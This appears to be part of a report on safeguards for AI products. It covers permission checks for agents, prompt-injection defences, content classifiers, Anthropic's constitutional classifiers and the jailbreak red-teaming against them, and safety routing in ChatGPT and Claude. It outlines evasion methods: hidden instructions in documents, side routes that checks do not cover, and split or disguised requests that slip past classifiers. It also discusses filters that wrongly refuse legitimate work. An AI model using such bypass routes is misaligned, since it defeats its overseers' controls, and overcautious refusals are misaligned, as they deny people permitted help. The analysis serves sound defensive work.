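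APPA keeps labels from spreading by using temporary copies of the agent. To read a suspicious web page, the agent starts a copy that can return only values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level from a list. The software then discards the copy, and the main agent never sees the page. A malicious page can still make the copy choose the wrong severity level, but it can't pass written instructions to the main agent. When a check blocks an action, APPA also lists permitted ways to continue, such as getting a manager's approval for that one call. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of company tasks with both features, 56.5% without the copies, and 35% without the list of ways to continue.

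Much of the drop in completed tasks may therefore come from blocking an action without offering an alternative. But APPA's figures probably overstate how well it works, because Kravchenko works for a vendor, Archestra, and the team designed both the 20 company scenarios and the policies for them. On a benchmark that others designed, APPA completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of tasks, again with no successful attacks.

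Odersky and colleagues avoid most of the loss in a different way. Their agent writes programs that handle confidential text without the agent's own model seeing it, and a compiler rejects any program that could leak the text. A separate, trusted model can summarize the text. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret leaked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave correct answers in 99.2% of the trials with ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3% without the protection. The researchers suspect the 83.3% figure partly reflects time limits in their tests. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks with o4-mini, their system completed 52.9% and CaMeL completed 81.4%, so neither design is better on every task.

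Planning ahead is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write out alternatives for whatever might appear, which took about 40 branches per plan, compared with about four on the AgentDojo benchmark. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the protection. Attackers could still mislead the agents with a fake cookie notice, because the plan allowed them to click on cookie notices.

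### Other routes to the same action

The email policy controls only the email tool. If the assistant can also run commands, an attacker can use the hidden line to tell it to upload the contract to a website, and the software never checks that upload against the email policy. An attacker needs only one open route, so even a perfect check on email may just lead the attacker to use another. Accidents can also happen through a route the policy doesn't cover, as when the PocketOS agent reached the database with a key it happened to find.

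Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, studied how many such routes common safeguards cover. They identified 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, including calls to tools on other machines, direct network connections, and background programs that keep running after the agent has finished. They then worked out which routes a check can see from eight positions. The main results are:

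| Position of the check | Routes checked, of 15 | What the check can see |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of web-based tools | 1 | Full content of the tool call |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct internet access blocked | 3, and 1 more blocked | Full content of the tool call |
| The agent's own permission system | 5 | Tool, arguments and session |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | Files and network addresses, but not which tool or session |

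The counts leave out routes whose coverage depends on the setup. Five routes are not covered by any check outside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles nearly every file and network operation. Adding a gateway to the agent's own permission system gives the checks more information but covers no additional routes. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified are in the positions with narrow coverage.

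The researchers also tested real software by running 15 fixed actions through two agent programs, Pi and OpenClaw, with controls that included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the gateway agentgateway and the kernel-level tool ActPlane. No language model took part, so every run performed the same actions. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and guardscope compared this record with each control's log. It classed an action as "checked" if the control evaluated it, "prevented" if something else blocked it, and "bypassed" if it took effect without any check.

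Pi's permission system and Microsoft's gateway together checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs, reading credentials and opening network connections. ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls, although a control in the kernel should in principle cover them. The two setups together would apparently have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues did not test that combination.

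The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 routes, so the rest of the coverage table relies on analysis. "Checked" means only that a control could allow or block the action, and a badly written rule may still allow a harmful one.

Even when a route has a check, the check can fail to run. Shaw tested his own system, Oathpost, which applies one policy at four points. The decisions at those points agreed in all 1,865 comparisons the tests could make. But in five cases with very large whole numbers (2⁵³ or more), the check inside a coding agent never consulted the policy. The system refused these calls if an administrator had set it to refuse calls without a decision, but did not stop them under the default setting. For this reason, the wholesaler's policy is to send no email when the check can't run.

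Often the simplest way to stop a model from getting around a limit is to remove the access it would need to do so. An assistant that only searches files and sends email needs no command line, no keys and no internet access apart from the services it uses. Removing access is much harder with a coding agent, which needs much of it for ordinary work.

### Keeping the agent useful

Tight limits can make an agent much less useful. A request such as "do what this customer's email asks" requires the agent to take instructions from untrusted text, which CaMeL prevents. Staff may also switch to a less restricted assistant if theirs refuses half of its tasks.

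One option is to give each agent a narrower job. For example, a wholesaler's purchasing assistant loses little if it can't do things that nobody in purchasing needs. But choosing the tools afresh for every task can remove some that the agent needs. *NOMOS* (2026) tested this approach on a set of AgentDojo tasks. Removing tools that seemed unnecessary lowered the attack success rate from 46.5% to 11.8%, but it also lowered the task completion rate from 79.2% to 58.3%. NOMOS's own method instead checked each tool call against rules derived from a written policy. With this method, no attack succeeded, and the completion rate was 8.3 percentage points lower than without a defence. That difference is only four of 48 runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

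Permissions can also vary with the possible harm. Tallam and Miller propose three levels. The agent could read ordinary data freely. Changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if they rely on untrusted data. Irreversible or external actions would need full checks and stronger approval. Tallam and Miller did not test the proposal with CaMeL. It depends partly on keeping confirmations rare, because people tend to ignore frequent ones, as Odersky and colleagues note.

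An agent needs less permission in advance for actions that people can undo. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from five countries advise organizations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency while the technology matures. The guidance also recommends starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

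Undo works well for many bookings, and for edited files if the system keeps old versions. It doesn't work for leaks, because the recipient already has a copy. The wholesaler can therefore let the assistant reorganize a shared folder fairly freely, but keep strict rules for any email that leaves the company.

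## How well do input and output filters work, and what do they cost?

Some filters have to judge what a text means, for example whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone make a weapon. The wholesaler's mail software can be right every time because it only compares an address with a contact list, but no list can settle a question about meaning. A filter that judges meaning will therefore sometimes block harmless text and sometimes let harmful text through, and whoever runs it has to choose how much of each to accept.

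### Five kinds of filter

The simplest filters are word rules, which block any text containing a listed phrase. They are fast and predictable, but users can get around them by rewording, and they also block a nurse or novelist who has a good reason to use the phrase.

Products that accept images can compute a fingerprint of each upload and look it up in a database of fingerprints of known illegal images. A match is strong evidence that the upload is one of those images, and some kinds of fingerprint still match after someone resizes the image. The method can't recognize an illegal image that isn't in the database.

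A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. It can recognize a harmful request in words that nobody thought to list. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are two such classifiers that can be downloaded. If the policy changes, developers may have to label new examples and train the classifier again.

A builder can also give a general language model a written policy and ask it whether to block a text. Changing the rules then only requires editing the policy, but this kind of check is slow and expensive. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, OpenAI therefore uses smaller classifiers to choose what its Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs the reasoner without delaying the answer.

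Probes use the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each token to predict the next. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. This adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Google DeepMind uses probes to catch people misusing Gemini for cyberattacks, as *Exstill* also reports.

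| Filter | Where it usually sits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Word rules | Before or after the model | New wording gets through |
| Matching known files | At upload | New files get through |
| Trained classifier | Before the model, after it, or both | Errors on text unlike its training examples |
| General model with a written policy | Before or after the model, often only for doubtful cases | Slow, and sensitive to how the policy is worded |
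| Probe | Inside the main model | Needs access to the activations, which a builder using an API normally lacks |

### From a score to a decision

The product blocks every text whose score reaches a threshold, so a lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also stops more harmless ones.

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured this trade-off with Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question the developer writes. They placed it around Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and used 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark of innocent questions that sound dangerous.

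The comparison covered three set-ups. In the first, the model had no filter. In the second, Jev blocked every prompt that it scored at 0.5 or more. In the third, which was tiered, Jev blocked only prompts that it scored at 0.9 or more and let those below 0.3 straight through. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer, which Jev then judged.

| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Answers sent to the second check |
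|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) | None |
| One input threshold | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) | None |
| Tiers | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) | 79 of 970 (8.1%) |

A better threshold for the simple input filter would have achieved more than adding the tiers did. With its threshold raised to 0.765, the filter refused 4.0% of the harmless prompts, as the tiers did, and let the model answer only 4.6% of the harmful ones. With tuned tiers, the model answered 3.9% of the harmful prompts. This small advantage disappeared when Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned both set-ups on part of the prompts and tested them on the rest. Both then let the model answer 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of the harmless ones, although the tuning had aimed to keep those refusals to at most 10%.

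The second check was not very accurate. One of the researchers read the 13 answers it blocked and found that 6 were safe. One reason may be that Jev saw the answer without the question. In the tiered set-up, "What is suicide?" got an answer that the simple filter would have blocked, but a question about choking an opponent in judo still went unanswered.

These rates don't carry over directly to a real product. The harmless questions in XSTest are deliberately easy to mistake for harmful ones, so the refusal rate for everyday harmless questions should be much lower than 10.8%. Answers to harmful prompts also aren't always harmful. In a sample of 40 such answers from the unfiltered model, 34 contained harmful content. The input filter's results also depend on the harmful prompts used to test it. It let through 0.4% of those from AdvBench, a benchmark of blatant requests, and 7.5% of those from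 XSTest, so a vendor who reported only the AdvBench result would make the filter look almost perfect.

### When harm is rare

False alarms make up an even larger share of all alarms when harm is rarer than in the wholesaler's example. Suppose a large chatbot handles 100 million exchanges a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

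| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful exchanges | 950 | 50 |
| 99,999,000 harmless exchanges | About 100,000 | About 99.9 million |

The share of flags that are right is

base rate × catch rate ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

In this example, about 100,950 exchanges are flagged, and 950 of them (0.9%) are harmful. If the chatbot suspended every account with a flagged exchange, it would suspend about 105 innocent users for each guilty one. Refusing the flagged exchanges is more defensible, since it affects only one harmless exchange in a thousand.

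Catching all 1,000 harmful exchanges would raise the share of correct flags only to 1.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise that share to 8.7%. Underestimating the false positive rate even slightly can therefore mean many more false alarms than expected. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), an email filter with a 1% false positive rate sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts get 750. A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless emails could easily miss that difference.

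Using two checks in a row, called a cascade, can reduce both false alarms and cost. Suppose a cheap first check sends 5 million of the chatbot's 100 million exchanges to a better but more expensive check, including 990 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If the second check catches 96% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches about 950 harmful exchanges and produces about 50,000 false alarms. The expensive check runs on only 5% of all exchanges.

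The first check can wrongly flag millions of exchanges a day because these errors only use some extra computing and don't cause refusals. The 10 harmful exchanges it misses are more serious because they never reach the second check, so developers set the first check's threshold low.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The best-documented filters in a major chatbot are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules describing forbidden and permitted content. For example, it forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry.

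In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned these rules into training data. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers then had the examples translated, rephrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless requests to limit false alarms. They used this data to train one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the software stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold.

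The study tested two versions with very different drawbacks. In the prototype test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but none of them found one. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

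One attack appeared to succeed against the prototype because of faulty software around the classifier. The classifier correctly flagged the output, but the product could still send up to 128 more tokens afterward.

The improved version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms on two sets of test prompts below fixed limits. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

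The 86% is not the success rate of jailbreaks in general. Sharma and colleagues removed prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, so the remaining ones were unusually strong. They also used a sample of prompts from the human test to compare the classifiers with training:

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
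| With safety training and the input classifier | 2% |
| With safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Against these attacks, the filters helped much more than the training did. But the participants had written the prompts for a system with filters, and often succeeded by turning the question into a more innocent one. The models also date from 2024, so the comparison may differ for better-trained models.

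In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version of its classifiers for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions made more than 300,000 attempts. Four people or teams passed all eight, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in a real product it could have fixed them. Three months later, it introduced the classifiers with Claude Opus 4.

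### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. An attacker could split a request into harmless-looking pieces and have the model put them together, or have the model disguise its answer so that a classifier that checks only the answer would not detect it.

Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. Because the drop varies by attack, attackers may find one that weakens the model less.

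To catch disguised answers, the researchers used an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. It used 50% more computing than the two older classifiers. To save money, the researchers put another classifier in front of it that needs about a third as much computing and passes on about 10% of the traffic. Together, the pair uses about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) of the computing that the exchange classifier would need to check all the traffic alone.

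In the final version, a probe does the first screening. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. It is hard to train a probe to screen text as it appears, because a harmful answer can begin just like a harmless one. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and, in training, gave most weight to the places where its scores for harm were highest. The averaging keeps a single odd word from stopping an answer, and the weighting lets the probe score a harmless opening as harmless.

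When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either filter alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The next table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here means one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

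| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the filters need less computation. The final version adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

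Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%. The improvement is smaller in the newer study's own comparison, where the older design refused only 0.073% and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the filter scored real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. At that rate, the chatbot with 100 million exchanges a day would refuse 50,000 of them. At most 1,000 of these could be harmful, so at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes.

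The evidence on jailbreaks is also weaker than the number of attempts suggests. If the final version were as vulnerable as the older design, we would expect about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final version when Anthropic published the results. However, experts outside the reward programme found some for the cascade with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

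Other developers now use the same approach. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is an open-weight classifier trained from a constitution, so a builder can run it without depending on a model's developer. It returns a safe or unsafe label and the most likely kind of harm, and the builder's software can then block the request, send it to another model or flag it for human review. A filter helps only while it is running. Constantin (2026) reports, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon classifiers were off.

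### Why some policies can't have a perfect filter

Better classifiers can reduce both kinds of error, but for some policies no program can eliminate both. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce any finite text. A perfect filter, one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, exists exactly when the policy is *decidable*, meaning some algorithm can determine for any text whether it breaks the policy.

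If there is such an algorithm, the filter can simply run it on every output. To prove the converse, suppose that a perfect filter exists and take any text *w*:

1. Run the model with every combination of prompt and random seed, one after another, until it produces *w*. The search must succeed eventually, because the model can produce any text.
2. Give the filter *w* and the prompt that produced it.
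3. Read off the verdict. The filter is perfect, so the verdict is correct.

These steps are an algorithm that decides the policy, so if the policy is undecidable, no perfect filter can exist. Any filter for it will be wrong about infinitely many texts, because if there were only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could in principle make the filter perfect by adding a list of corrections.

A filter can enforce a ban on certain phrases by searching for them, but no filter can always determine whether a program would delete files when run. For any program P that deletes nothing, someone could write a new program that runs P and then deletes a file. The new program deletes the file only if P finishes, so a perfect filter would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

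The theorem matters less in practice than its title suggests. Real products limit the length of an answer, so the possible outputs are finite, and a table of correct verdicts exists in principle even if nobody could write it. The theorem also does not account for how often each text occurs. Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden text and almost never blocks a permitted one. It passes only the permitted texts on a finite list that covers nearly all use. No general procedure can construct such filters for an undecidable policy, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a high error rate in practice.

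Builders have a reason to check actions where they can. A program can't always determine from another program's code whether that code will delete a file, but software that monitors every attempted deletion can block each one.

### Putting a limit on the error rate

A builder can still get a reliable upper limit on a filter's miss rate by testing it on examples that played no part in its design. Suppose the filter misses *k* of *m* attacks. The upper limit is the miss rate *r* that satisfies

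P(at most *k* misses in *m* attacks, if the true miss rate is *r*) = δ

where δ is the accepted chance of error. If a filter misses 5 of 100 attacks and δ is 10%, the limit is 9.1%. With a higher true miss rate, so good a result would have had less than a 10% chance.

The limit has to be higher if the builder tries many filters and keeps the best, because that filter may have done well by luck. With 20 candidates, a simple correction divides δ by 20. For the filter that missed 5 of 100 attacks, this raises the limit to 13.5%.

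Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, used this method to choose the written policy for a general model acting as a filter. The builder sets the highest acceptable miss rate, and the software searches for the wording that passes the most harmless texts without exceeding that rate. One of their procedures, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites the policy in response to the filter's mistakes. It restricts how much information from the test examples the search can use, because otherwise the search could fit the wording to those examples and the limit on the miss rate would no longer hold.

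They compared the result with existing filters on two sets of prompt injections. BIPIA contains instructions hidden in outside material, like the line in the wholesaler's price list, and Deepset contains direct attempts by users.

| Filter | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: harmless texts passed | Deepset: attacks missed | Deepset: harmless texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 88% | 88% | 55% | 99% |
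| Google's Model Armor | 94% | 98% | 72% | 98% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 13% | 78% | 7% | 14% |
| PIGuard | 15% | 86% | 8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, simple policy | 38% | 93% | 35% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, CRISP with a 20% limit | 14% | 85% | 5% | 99% |

A builder needs to know how often a filter misses attacks and how often it blocks harmless texts, measured on material like their own. Model Armor blocked very few harmless texts, but it also stopped few attacks. Prompt Guard caught most attacks in both datasets but blocked 86% of the harmless texts in Deepset. GPT-5.4-mini with the optimized policy did about as well as PIGuard, and Jawad and colleagues got that result without training a model.

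Every certified policy wording stayed within its limit on fresh test examples, but strict limits could make the filter block many harmless texts. With the older GPT-4o-mini, CRISP's filter passed only 58% of the harmless texts in BIPIA under a 10% limit, compared with 86% under a 30% limit. With GPT-5.4-mini, it passed 78% and 89% under the same limits, so tightening the limit blocked fewer additional harmless texts with the better model.

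The guarantee covers only data like the test data, so it doesn't extend to an attacker who studies the filter and keeps trying. Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attempts separately, allowing up to 100 per attack against GPT-4o-mini. With policies from two ordinary optimization methods, about 80% of attacks eventually got through. With the policy certified at 10%, no more than 7% did, but that policy also blocked many harmless texts.

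Ordinary changes in use, such as a product's launch in a new country, can also invalidate the limit. Software can monitor for such changes. In 800 test runs described in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), one method detected 91.5% of changes in the incoming text and raised a false alarm in 5.6% of matching runs without a change. After an alarm, the builder would generally need new labelled examples to measure the filter's new error rate.

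### The people a filter wrongly stops

An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. Suppose 1% of the large chatbot's harmless exchanges concern chemistry, biology or computer security, and all the mistaken refusals occur in those exchanges. A rate of 0.05% across all traffic then means that people asking harmless questions about these subjects have about 5% of them refused.

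False alarms seem to be concentrated in scientific questions, though the degree is unknown. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Filters can block security research because it resembles an attack. Anthropic's filter, for instance, kept the ROGUE-AI team from testing Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 30 of the incidents the team had rebuilt.

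Writers have a similar problem with violent scenes. One harmless prompt in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's study asked how to stage a massacre for a television show. Jev gave the prompt a score of 0.41, so the simple input filter let it through. The tiered set-up blocked it because the model's answer scored 0.64. Checking the answer can therefore cause a refusal as well as prevent one.

A refusal can come at a bad moment for patients and victims of violence. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* reports that Jack Darcy, a Brisbane developer building a platform for trauma victims, told The Register that the safety filter settings in a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer worked after an update. Apps that dealt with subjects such as sexual violence stopped working properly. The update also changed the model, so some of the refusals may have come from its training rather than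 the filters. Either way, Google's update overrode settings that the apps' builders had chosen to suit their users.

Refusals can also make people less safe. Amer and colleagues argue that withheld information may be what someone needs to recognize a danger or find a remedy. A parent who asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed probably wants to avoid mixing them. So a lower miss rate doesn't always mean less harm overall.

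Developers can reduce these errors by training on harmless examples that closely resemble forbidden ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs each harmful category with such examples, so its developers can trace a wrong refusal to a particular category and add training data there. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that describing permitted content was essential for keeping refusals down. Builders can also measure refusals separately for the groups most likely to suffer them. A trauma service would learn far more from testing a few hundred of its users' real questions than from the average refusal rate across all of a chatbot's traffic.

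## What does routing requests to different models add?

When a filter wrongly blocks a chemistry student's question, the student gets no answer. If the product instead routes the question to a second model, the student still gets an answer, though it may be worse than the first model's. Routing also helps when a message is correctly flagged but a refusal would be a poor response, such as when someone writes that they want to die.

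Much routing has nothing to do with safety. When GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT in August 2025, it consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI, the choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as which answers users preferred and when they switched models by hand.

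A safety router can't learn from users' preferences alone, because someone who wants help with a weapon will prefer the model that gives it. Its mistakes are also harder for users to correct. If an ordinary router sends a hard question to a weak model, the user can pick a stronger one and ask again, but a safety router may deliberately override that choice.

### What the router knows and what it can do

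A safety router usually starts from a classifier's score for the message, and the product can add other information:

| Signal | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message | Catches open statements of distress or intent | The same words can be harmless or alarming |
| Conversation so far, and earlier ones | Shows what an ambiguous message probably means | The product must keep and interpret sensitive history |
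| Estimated age | Lets the product protect teenagers who gave a false birth date | Treats some adults as children |
| Verified status | Separates a known security team from an anonymous user | Shows who is asking, not what they will do |

A question about the height of a bridge means something different after an hour of talk about suicide. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about worrying parts of earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. OpenAI gives the notes to the model that answers, but a router could use them too.

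Once the router has flagged a message, it can send a person in distress to a more careful model, or send a request to a less capable model when a good answer would be dangerous. It can also trigger a fixed reply, such as a helpline number, or pass the conversation to a person, which is expensive and works only if someone is on duty.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's router

The first complaints were about the difficulty router. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes users who missed their favourite older models and resented losing control over which model answered. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for pro users and said it had fixed faults in the routing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model for users on the free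 plan and the cheap Go plan.

OpenAI added a safety router to ChatGPT. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send conversations with signs of "acute distress" to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because they had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

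By late September, OpenAI was testing the router on a wider range of conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system routed each message separately, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

Users could not turn the switching off, and many had not known to ask whether their messages had been rerouted. According to The Decoder, one user's technical review found that ChatGPT often rerouted harmless emotional messages, as well as questions about the model's own persona. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater".

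The complaint that the routing was secret is stronger than the complaint that users couldn't choose their model. A company can reasonably keep its least careful model from answering someone in crisis, but it could still have labeled the answer with the name of the model that produced it. A label might feel cold at such a moment, though a sudden, unexplained change of tone could too.

### How much a distress router can help

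Suppose ChatGPT's default model mishandles 10% of crisis messages, a more careful model mishandles 2%, and the router recognizes 80% of these messages. The overall failure rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

If the router recognizes only half of them, the rate rises to 6%. The next table adds a second default model that mishandles 4%:

| Crisis messages the router recognizes | Failures with the 10% default | Failures with the 4% default |
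|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% | 3% |
| 80% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| All | 2% | 2% |

The better default model without a router does almost as well as the worse default model with a good router, and clearly better than the worse model with a mediocre router.

The 3.6% is probably too low, because it assumes that the default model would fail equally often on the messages the router misses and the ones it recognizes. Messages subtle enough for the router to miss may well be harder for the default model too. If the default model mishandles 20% of the missed messages and 7.5% of the others, its average failure rate is still 10%, but the overall failure rate with the router becomes 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%, or 5.6%.

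Most rerouted messages may also come from people who are not in crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in a million. If the router recognized 400 of those 500 and wrongly flagged 1% of the remaining messages, it would reroute about 10,000 messages by mistake. These errors are tolerable if the careful model answers ordinary questions equally well, but they help explain why so many users noticed the switching.

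According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on October 3, 2025 made the fast GPT-5 Instant as good as the reasoning model at responding to messages showing distress. ChatGPT then began sending such messages to GPT-5 Instant. A router adds nothing when the default model is already as careful as the alternative, so from then on routing mainly affected people who had chosen an older model, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

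### Routing by estimated age

Age prediction usually works on whole accounts instead of single messages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active, and the age the user gave. If the system predicts the user may be under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play. It also defaults to the safer version when unsure, which protects more teenagers but misclassifies more adults.

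The protections now form a separate version called ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system can switch an account to this version even if its owner gave an adult birth date. OpenAI then notifies the user, who can restore the adult version by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

OpenAI concedes that the prediction is "not perfect", but neither document gives an error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults ended up in the teen version, and that some objected to giving more personal details to leave it. YouTube's age prediction also wrongly restricted "countless" adult accounts, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026), which gives no error rate either.

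Estimating a user's age correctly helps only if the version for teenagers is safer. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, used more than 4,000 prompts to compare ChatGPT's behaviour before and after the teen version launched. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role play, but other protections failed and some got worse. Some tests used accounts linked to a parent, so a wrong guess about age is unlikely to explain the failures in those tests.

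### Falling back to a less capable model

Better training can make it unnecessary to route distressed users to a different model. But it increases the need to route dangerous requests to a weaker model, because the more a model knows about viruses or software flaws, the more an attacker gains by using it instead of its weaker predecessor.

OpenAI used this kind of routing for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Classifiers scanned for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion" of traffic and acknowledged that the system might flag legitimate work. Once again, the switching began before most versions of the product could notify users.

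For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mostly replaced switching models with delaying the answer. When a request about cybersecurity or biology looks risky, OpenAI runs a further check before showing the answer, and the user may choose to retry with a weaker model. This control does not silently switch models in Codex. But if an account has many flagged requests, OpenAI can temporarily run the extra check on every request it sends to the stronger models, whatever the subject. A series of mistaken flags can therefore slow down a security engineer's unrelated work.

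Anthropic still switches models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out its current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2:

| Flagged request | What happens in Anthropic's apps by default |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry with possible dangerous uses | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Certain work on developing leading AI models | Claude Opus 5 answers |
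| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers |

The app shows a notice and labels the answer with the model's name. The change lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, whereas ChatGPT switches message by message. Users can turn automatic switching off, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they still don't get Fable's answer.

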